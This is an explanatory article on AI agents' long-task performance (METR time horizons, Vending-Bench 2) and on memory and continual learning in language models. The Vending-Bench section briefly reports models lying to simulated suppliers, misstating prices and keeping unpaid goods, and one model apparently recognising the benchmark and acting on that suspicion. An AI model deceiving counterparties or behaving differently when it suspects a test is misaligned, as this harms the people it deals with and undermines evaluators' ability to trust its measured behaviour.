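The plan, the list and the individual edits form a simple hierarchy, so in this sense agents can already do some hierarchical planning. But the plan is a prediction in words, and the agent has no equivalent of the rules of Go, which let AlphaGo calculate where its moves would lead. The agent often learns that a plan won't work only when a test fails. Mistakes found this way are much easier to fix on a website than partway through a degree. On longer tasks, agents also need a way to remember what they intend to do. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which agents run a simulated business, includes tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

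### Compounding error and recovery

Long tasks are hard partly because small risks add up. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. This chance falls to 50% after ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Steps at which the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
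| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks ten times as long. A user who tries short tasks would barely notice an improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step, but over 1,000 steps it turns near-certain failure into a fair chance of success. The tasks AI completes can therefore get longer quickly even when gains in accuracy look modest.

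The model assumes that every error is fatal, which is seldom true. Programmers make many mistakes and still deliver working software because most of the mistakes show up in time to fix. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but catches and repairs 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage. The task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, even though its error rate is unchanged. Retries have a similar effect if the agent can tell which attempt succeeded. Four independent attempts at a task with a 50% success rate give a 94% chance of at least one success.

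An agent can recover from an error only if the error becomes visible and the step can be reversed. Software work often meets both conditions, but other work may not. An agent can quickly undo a bad edit to code, for example, but it cannot take back an email to a customer. Some errors also make later ones more likely, as when an agent writes a false assumption into its plan and builds on it for hours. Repeated attempts by the same model are seldom fully independent, because the model tends to misunderstand a task in the same way each time.

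### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete. This measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task much sooner than a human would. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review thinks people often misinterpret the measure because it is complex.

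METR pays people to do many of its tasks, and pays extra for speed or success. The software blog emptysqua.re explains that people failed by giving up, handing in a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so two and eight hours average to four hours rather than five. AI models then attempt the same tasks without a time limit.

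For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The curve can be written as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the success rate is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%, and it is much shorter than h. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

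These two points can test the compounding-error model. If every minute of work carried the same risk of fatal error, the 50% horizon would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or 3.1, times the 80% horizon. For GPT-5 it was 5.5 times, which gives a β of about 0.8. For a 23-hour task, ten times the 50% horizon, the fitted curve predicts a 13% success rate, while the constant-risk model predicts 0.1%. The 13% is a rough estimate because METR had few tasks that long, but GPT-5's success rate clearly declined more slowly with task length than simple compounding implies. Recovery from errors may be part of the reason. Another reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and a model that knows how to do a task may finish it however long it takes a person.

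The table shows how the 50% horizon grew. The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last row comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
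| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | – |

GPT-5's horizon is longer here than in tdo's post because METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is presumably its 50% horizon, since METR's headline numbers usually are. If the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is close to GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about seven hours. This estimate is rough, but it shows that the model would look much less capable to an employer who needs reliable work.

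In METR's original data, the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. With the January 2026 tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Faisal put the rate in November 2026 at one doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours, the length of a working week. By March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

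Horizons differ between kinds of work. In a 2025 comparison, METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, though they were growing at a similar rate. Even within AI research, success depends on the type of task as well as its length. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

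### How far to trust the horizons

METR has weak evidence for its longest time horizons. In January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, estimating the times for the rest. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Models were also solving nearly all the tasks, which made the results sensitive to small statistical choices. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The choice of tasks can matter more. When METR revised its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

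*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The new task set includes much longer tasks, so a horizon of a working week is better supported than it would have been in spring. But the post's full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Equal steps on METR's chart may not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, so some of the early growth that made the chart famous was easier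 to achieve than it looked.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that an error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's average ignores, lengthens horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the growth rate.

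None of these corrections accounts for METR's tasks being tidier than most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projected horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the best model on 1 September, he projects an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He reconstructed the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's general index rather than taking it from a METR measurement, and it is well above the seven hours suggested earlier for GPT-6 Astra. When Naam matches the projections to the companies' own models, they are still 33 and 41 times the internal figures.

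The OpenAI data look less bleak at 50% success. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen. A 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours alongside an 80% horizon of 12 minutes implies that success falls very slowly as tasks get longer, with many short requests failing and many long ones succeeding. Length is then a poor guide to whether an agent will complete a task at work. Some of the failures may have little to do with AI, and Naam considers the objection that some real requests are impossible. If 15% of them were, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. METR removes broken and confusing tasks from its set, which an office can't do with real requests.

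Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to what people infer from the chart. People who post it often imply that AI may soon replace much of the world's office staff. Data on well-specified software tasks cannot support that conclusion without evidence that the results also hold for other work.

### Running a business for a year

Vending-Bench 2 tests agents on a task with no single right answer. A model receives $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock and sets prices. Sales depend on the weather, the season and the day of the week. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the test ends early if the model cannot pay this fee on more than ten consecutive days. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000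 messages.

The table gives average final balances from September 2026, as reported on the benchmark's website and in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
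| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

All of these models made a profit and stayed in business for the year, which is good evidence of endurance. The best models used their tools at a steady rate until the end and found goods at low prices. But the results do not match the models' general ability. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, the model it replaced, and Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November despite being one of the two strongest public models on Epoch AI's index.

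Fable 5.2 may have done badly because it recognised the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recalled details of how the benchmark's paper modelled demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, missing the wholesale discounts. Refusing to spend money now to lower costs later would show poor foresight in a real business, but here the model could equally have been cautious because it suspected a trick, so its low rank is ambiguous evidence about planning.

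The scoring also rewards planning only as far as the last day, because only the bank balance on that day counts. A model therefore loses nothing by ruining a reputation that would have mattered in year two. Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had actually paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. Dishonesty was not necessary for a high score, though, since GPT-6 Astra earned one and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

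Most decisions in the simulation produce results within days or weeks, because that is how long it takes to sell a crate of drinks. A model can therefore do well by managing each week competently for 52 weeks. That is harder than it sounds, but it requires planning much less far ahead than choosing a degree does.

Agents have done worse in real businesses. In 2025 Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Eight of the businesses listed in early December 2026, including one that prints funeral programmes, had made a total of 11 sales and lost $1,142. Many human founders also lose money at first, so the ideas may still succeed, but these early results show that steadily managing a given business is easier for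 AI than finding one that people want.

### Office work and research

Models score much lower on tests based on professional work than one might expect from METR's horizons. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models in eleven fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology, and the best model scored 12%. They chose fields where the most capable AI would be worth the most money, so a model with a low score could still do well on ordinary office tasks. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked the newly released GPT-6.2 Astra first on the benchmark's 206 tasks.

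Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Even the two models in the title fell short, although they lead Epoch AI's own index of test performance. The staff know what a good result looks like on these tasks, but one research group's work is a small sample.

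AI companies report more success in their own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. A follow-up report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), examined where the company's coding agents remain uneven. The 46% figure for tasks of two to four hours comes from that report. An agent can thus complete some tasks that would take a person several days, yet fail at about half of those that take two to four hours.

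Teams of agents have worked for longer, as in the 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem and the 11 days on Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean kept errors from compounding in both projects, because once it has accepted a lemma, a later mistake cannot undo it. The work therefore resembles thousands of short tasks more than one long chain. People also supplied much of the high-level plan, since they directed the agents on Navier–Stokes and the Fermat project had an existing human proof to draw on.

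### Planning or only endurance?

In a week-long software project, the way a programmer divides the system into parts on Monday determines how much work there is on Thursday, and an agent that always chose badly would seldom finish. Completing longer tasks is therefore some evidence of foresight and hierarchical planning. But tests reduce the need for both. An agent that gets an error message within seconds can find a workable design by trial and error, where a person with slower feedback would have to think ahead. Someone else has also specified the goal and how to recognise success.

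METR has begun to examine what happens without this help. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not automate multi-week research projects fully and reliably.

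The November update added tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these tasks and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Designing a useful test requires foresight, because its value depends on what researchers will learn from it later. It also requires taste and knowledge of the field, so poor planning alone cannot explain the failure. Scoring an argument involves hardly any planning. These results are better evidence of weak judgement than of weak planning, although long plans also depend on good judgement.

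A better test would hold the amount of work constant and vary only the delay before an early choice shows its effects. If agents did as well with a delay of a thousand steps as with one of ten, their long horizons would reflect real foresight. No major benchmark isolates the effect of delay, so the claim that AI cannot plan far ahead rests mostly on tasks that are also vague, social or hard to grade.

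### From May to December 2026

The description "weak at planning" was already too broad when Hassabis spoke at I/O. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, and Opus 4.7 could run a simulated business for a year and finish with almost $11,000. His criticism was stronger for work that nobody had specified in advance, as METR's June evaluation of Mythos 5 soon confirmed.

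By December endurance had improved a great deal, with time horizons reaching about a working week and the best Vending-Bench balance up 42% since Opus 4.7. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with a clear check, but thought the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Agents could also divide large projects into parts when software could verify each one. There was much less sign of progress in the planning that Hassabis's student has to get right before the first lecture, which involves deciding what to aim for and committing resources to a distant result.

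## Memory and learning after training

The student in Hassabis's example knows far more after four years than on the first day. A language model that spent four years on a project would finish with the same weights it started with, so it would have to store everything it learned outside them.

### Weights, context and outside stores

Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday that her firm has changed its rules for travel expenses. The system could keep that information in three places.

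| Place | How information gets there | How long it lasts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training adjusts them | Until the developer changes the model | Adding one thing can damage others |
| Context window | The user, a tool or the model adds text | Until the conversation ends or the window fills up | Cost grows with length |
| Outside store, such as a file or database | A program saves text | Until someone deletes it | The model has to find the text and read it back into the context |

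When a user gives a model new rules, they enter the context window, and the model can apply them correctly for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation, the model no longer has them unless a program saved them.

Conversations don't change the weights because using a model and training it are separate processes. To answer a question, the computer multiplies the weights by other numbers but leaves them unchanged. A training step needs an example of what the output should have been, and the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, compared with 2 bytes for running the model. The same weights also serve huge numbers of people. If Monday's message changed them, every other customer would get a slightly different model, and one of them might be able to extract the firm's expense rules from it. Developers can train a later model on some of their users' conversations, but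 that model won't be ready by Tuesday.

Hassabis tends to discuss memory and continual learning together. This makes sense for someone who studied the brain, where both depend on changes in the connections between neurons. He told Kantrowitz that he considers learning "synonymous with intelligence". In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of the company Engram calls the two problems "two sides of the same coin" and says models now lack an understanding of new and changing situations more than they lack raw intelligence.

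Even people can learn a skill without remembering that they practised it. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new conscious memories after a brain operation in 1953. The psychologist Brenda Milner later had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. By contrast, a chatbot with a saved file can report what happened last week, but it is no more skilful at a task after doing it a hundred times.

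### What a long context costs

The simplest way to give a model a memory is to put everything into the context window. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information to pass on to them. The computer stores these keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

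Consider a model with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of size 128. These are the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up:

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB

A single conversation of a million tokens therefore needs about 330 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the weights occupy. The computer also has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so reading a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons.

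Designers have found ways to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts. In Google's Gemma 3, five out of every six layers attend to only the last 1,024 tokens, which cuts the storage for a very long text to roughly a sixth. DeepSeek's models store keys and values in compressed form. Both methods save a lot of memory, but they leave the model with less information about earlier text.

Hassabis compares the context window to human working memory, which holds about seven digits, so a million tokens seems large by comparison. He objects that developers store everything in the window, including unimportant or wrong information, and that finding the right item for a decision takes work even when storage is perfect. In the interview transcribed by StationLM, he agrees with host Garry Tan that the field is using "duct tape".

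His example is live video. He says a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of it, and an assistant that understood a month or two of its owner's life would need far more. At his rate, 16 waking hours a day for 30 days would take 1.44 billion tokens, or about 470 terabytes of memory in the model above. No realistic reduction in the memory used by keys and values makes that practical for every user, so such an assistant has to discard most of the video and needs a way to decide what to keep.

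### Why models use long contexts unevenly

A fact can be in the context window without having much effect on the answer. At each step, the model gives every earlier token a relevance score s, and turns the scores into shares of attention:

share of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Since the shares add up to 1, every extra token reduces the others' shares. Suppose one token matters and scores 10 points higher than the rest, which all score the same.

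| Tokens in context | Share of the one that matters |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% |

To keep 96% of the attention among a million tokens, the important token's score would need to lead the others by about 17 points. Real models have many attention heads, and some can learn to pick out a token that sharply, so this calculation illustrates the difficulty rather than predicting how a model will perform. Training offers few chances to learn such long-range links, because few documents contain a sentence on page 900 that makes sense only to someone who has read page 3.

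The position of information in a prompt also affects how well models use it. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when the document was near the beginning or the end. When it was in the middle of 20 documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo could do worse than with no documents.

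Questions that share no words with the answer are even harder. NoLiMa, a 2025 test by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, hides a sentence in a text, for example that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, then asks which character has been to Dresden, where the opera house is. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models lost more than half of theirs. Newer models are much better at long texts, but OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that a fuller context window "can slightly impair performance".

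### Search, notes and retraining

An alternative is to store text outside the model and fetch only the passages relevant to a question. A program splits the text into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and pastes them into the context. This takes little computation, the user can see which passages the answer relied on, and anyone maintaining the text can remove a fact by deleting the line that states it.

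The search fails when a relevant passage does not resemble the question. For example, a request for a good restaurant near the office may not turn up a saved message about the user's shellfish allergy. The risk is greater when a question depends on several passages. If the search finds each of three passages 90% of the time, it finds all three only 73% of the time. The search may also return last year's expense rules alongside this year's, leaving the model to work out which apply.

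Notes and summaries avoid some of this because the model chooses what to record while the situation is still in its context. When a long task fills the context window, many agents now replace the older part with a summary, which developers call compaction. Tan mentioned agents with "dream cycles at night", which Hassabis thought were pretty cool. But a summary has to leave things out before anyone knows which details will matter. If each summary preserved 95% of the useful details in the one before, about 36% would be left after twenty rounds. Mistakes in the notes are also hard to catch, because the model treats them as established in later sessions.

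Periodic retraining does change the weights. ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of scores, has entries for OpenAI's GPT-6 on 2 September 2026, GPT-6.1 on 29 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. A new version need not contain newer knowledge, but this pace would allow developers to update models several times a year. Starting from scratch each time would be wasteful. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues showed, with models of up to 10 billion weights, that continuing to train an existing model can match full retraining if some of the old data is mixed in with the new. Retraining suits public knowledge, such as election results or a new programming language, but it is a poor way to learn one firm's expense rules, which are private and may change again before the next version comes out.

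### Updating the weights during use

The obvious way to teach a model Monday's new rules is to run a few training steps on them that evening. One difficulty is that a model learns surprisingly little from reading something once. In 2025, researchers at MIT trained a small language model on a passage and then asked it questions without showing it the passage. Training on the passage alone raised its accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. With their system, SEAL, accuracy reached 47.0%. SEAL used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write its own study material, such as lists of what the passage implies, and trained it on that material as well as the passage.

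A model can also recall a fact from its weights in one direction but not the other. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when given her name, it could name her son only about a third of the time. Models don't have this problem when the fact is in the context window. This is a good practical argument for notes, since a model can use a fact there more flexibly than one in its weights.

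The larger difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old knowledge. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They trained a small network on sums that involve adding one, then on sums that involve adding two, and the network quickly lost its ability to do the first set.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows why. Its output is a times the first input plus b times the second. With a = b = 1, it has learned to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and it must now learn to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on the new case alone raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, because b is multiplied by zero. The network then gets the new case right but outputs 4 instead of 2 for the old one. If training alternates between the two cases, the weights settle at a = 3 and b = −1, which gets both right. The network could therefore fit both cases, but training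 on the new one alone did nothing to preserve the old answer.

This mixing of old examples into new training is called replay. DQN, the program behind DeepMind's Atari results, kept its most recent million frames and trained on random samples of them. Hassabis described this to Tan as replaying "successful trajectories", although the published version also sampled failures. Its main purpose was to keep the network from learning only from what had just happened on the screen. Language models may not need much replay. Ibrahim and colleagues found that 5% old data was enough when the new text resembled the old, and used 25% when they switched from English to German. But replay requires access to the old data, and a company that wants to teach an open model its own procedures usually doesn't have the developer's training text.

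DeepMind published a method without replay in 2017, with Hassabis among its authors. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how important each weight is to the old task and adds a penalty for changing it:

penalty = (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the weight's old value, θᵢ its new one, Fᵢ its importance and λ the overall strength of the protection. The method helped one network learn several Atari games in sequence. But as tasks accumulate, the method protects more of the weights, which leaves the network less capacity to learn anything new.

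Another approach changes very few weights. Lin and colleagues tested it before the Engram interview, in a 2025 paper on sparse memory finetuning. They gave a model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. Ordinary training on the new facts cut the model's score on an older set of general-knowledge questions by 89%. A popular method that trains a small add-on cut it by 71%. The sparse method cut it by 11% while teaching the model a similar amount. Even an 11% loss would soon add up if it happened every week.

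Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. Sutton and colleagues developed it for a related problem, in which networks gradually become worse at learning anything new. In one experiment, a standard network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Continual backprop keeps resetting a few of the least used units, so the network always has some fresh ones. This work is good evidence about the ability to keep learning, but weaker evidence about keeping old knowledge. Sutton has just founded Oak Lab, a company that depends on solving both problems.

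### Sleep, memory and imagination

Hassabis thinks the brain shows how to add new knowledge without losing old knowledge. According to an influential 1995 theory by James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly, the brain uses two systems. The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain, records an experience quickly. The cortex learns slowly. The hippocampus replays the experience to it many times, mixed with others, until the experience fits in with existing knowledge. Without the slow system, each new event would overwrite older ones, as in McCloskey and Cohen's network.

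This transfer is called consolidation, and much of it seems to happen during sleep. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded cells in the hippocampus of rats. Cells that had been active together while the rats explored tended to be active together again when the rats slept. Hassabis emphasises REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, but the strongest evidence of this replay comes from deep non-REM sleep. In the interview on Versolexis, Harry Stebbings asked Hassabis why AI still had no continual learning. Hassabis said that nobody had worked out how to integrate new learning into systems that took months to train, and that AI may need something like consolidation.

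Hassabis's doctoral research tested the hypothesis that people use the same brain mechanisms to remember a scene and to imagine one. In 2007 Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Seralynne Vann and Eleanor Maguire asked five people with amnesia, all with damage to the hippocampus on both sides, to imagine situations such as lying on a beach in a tropical bay. Ten healthy people did the same. Four of the five patients described disconnected fragments, with little sense of a space around them. The fifth performed normally, perhaps because part of the hippocampus still worked.

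The finding attracted wide attention, but other scientists disputed it. In 2010 Larry Squire and colleagues reported that their patients with hippocampal damage imagined future events about as well as anyone else, and suggested that the earlier patients might have had more extensive injuries. Even if the original result holds, it comes from only five people, which is a small sample on which to base a theory of intelligence.

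The 2007 study is a better argument for connecting memory with planning and imagination than for learning after training. According to McDowell's transcript, Jennifer Aaker summed up the study's lesson as "To imagine you have to have lived" when she introduced Hassabis at Stanford. But a video generator with fixed weights can generate any number of videos of tropical beaches, even though it remembers nothing from one user to the next. It evidently needs a great deal of stored knowledge to do so, which it gets from pretraining.

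### Titans and Nested Learning

Google researchers have tried to build something between the context window and the weights. Titans, which Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni presented at the end of 2024, adds a small network that keeps learning while the model reads. It has to produce the right value v when given a key k. Leaving out a term that carries over recent changes, each token updates this memory M as follows:

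M ← (1 − α) M − θ ∇‖M(k) − v‖²

The last part is large when the memory's output is far from v, so surprising tokens change the memory most. θ sets the size of the change, and α makes the memory fade. In the simplest case, M is a single number that starts at 0 and should be 1. With θ = 0.25 and no fading, it becomes 0.5 after one exposure, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. Each step is smaller because there is less surprise. If α were always 0.01, the memory would lose half of what it had stored after 69 tokens, so the model learns during training to vary α according to the text.

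Titans' memory has a fixed size, so it does not grow with the text as keys and values do. Behrouz and colleagues reported good results at finding facts in texts of more than 2 million tokens, but new material eventually crowds out old. Surprise is also an imperfect guide to importance, because a random string of digits is very surprising but rarely worth remembering. In the published design, the memory starts afresh with each new text, while the main weights stay fixed. Titans therefore improves how a model handles long texts, but developers would have to save and protect its memory before it could learn a job.

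Nested Learning, which Behrouz, Mirrokni and others published in November 2025, extends the idea to several update speeds. It compares today's models to people with a form of amnesia who remember their distant past and can follow the present but cannot form new lasting memories. A transformer has one part that reacts to every token and another that never changes after pretraining. The new design, Hope, adds blocks that update at intervals between these two extremes, so that faster blocks can track recent text and slower ones can keep what proves useful over longer stretches.

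This resembles the division between hippocampus and cortex and is the kind of new architecture Hassabis hopes for. Hope did better than ordinary transformers and Titans on several language and long-text tests, but the versions tested had at most 1.3 billion weights, and many ideas that help small models add nothing to large ones. Slow blocks can also lose what they have learned, though more slowly.

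### Learning an unfamiliar game

Tests of AI memory usually measure recall of facts. LongMemEval, from 2024, has 500 questions about long chat histories, including some where the user's circumstances have changed and some that the chats do not answer. CL-bench, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University published in February 2026, is harder. Models must apply new material they are given, such as the rules of an invented legal system. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. That model is now a year old, and current ones may do better.

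ARC-AGI-3 tests learning from experience, and results on such tests can go out of date quickly. Its tasks are small games on a coloured grid, with no instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes compared with the number people needed, so a player who tries everything scores low.

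| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Memory accounts for a good part of the early failures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official test program deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The program also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote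 a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

OpenAI stood to benefit from this explanation, since Anthropic's Opus 5 had overtaken its model five days earlier. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with and without such settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, and those for four levels are below.

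| Reasoning effort | Only the notes the model chose to keep | Retained reasoning and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

This is close to a controlled experiment on memory, because the model and the games are the same in both columns. A fuller record of past work helped far more than extra thinking. Astra did better with that record at the lowest thinking setting than with notes alone at the highest. But memory can't explain the whole rise since May. Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored below 10% in the same format, so the newer model was also much better at working out the games.

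At maximum effort with the fuller record, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It created its own shorthand for objects, rules and plans. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote programs for each game, such as one to navigate a maze and another to predict where the guards would move.

Other developers had already found that a program works well as an agent's memory. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists developers' self-reported scores on the public games. In July, an agent called baseline1, which writes a Python model of each game and checks it before planning, scored 99.0% for $400. In May, an agent that carried changed weights from game to game had scored 63.1% for $4,788. The agents may have used different underlying models, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods, but it does show that an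 agent can learn a game's rules without changing its weights.

These games are small, though, with fixed rules and a definite end, which is partly why ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of AGI. Most smaller models still score close to zero, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. A model starts each game with the same weights and need not remember the last one. A test of continual learning would have to give one system a long series of related jobs, then check whether it did the hundredth better than the first and whether it could still do the first.

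### Does AI need a breakthrough here?

In the Y Combinator interview, Hassabis said there was about a 50% chance that AGI needs another big idea. He was more certain that the lack of continual learning limits agents in practice. He said they do not adapt well to the setting they work in, which keeps them from doing whole tasks without supervision.

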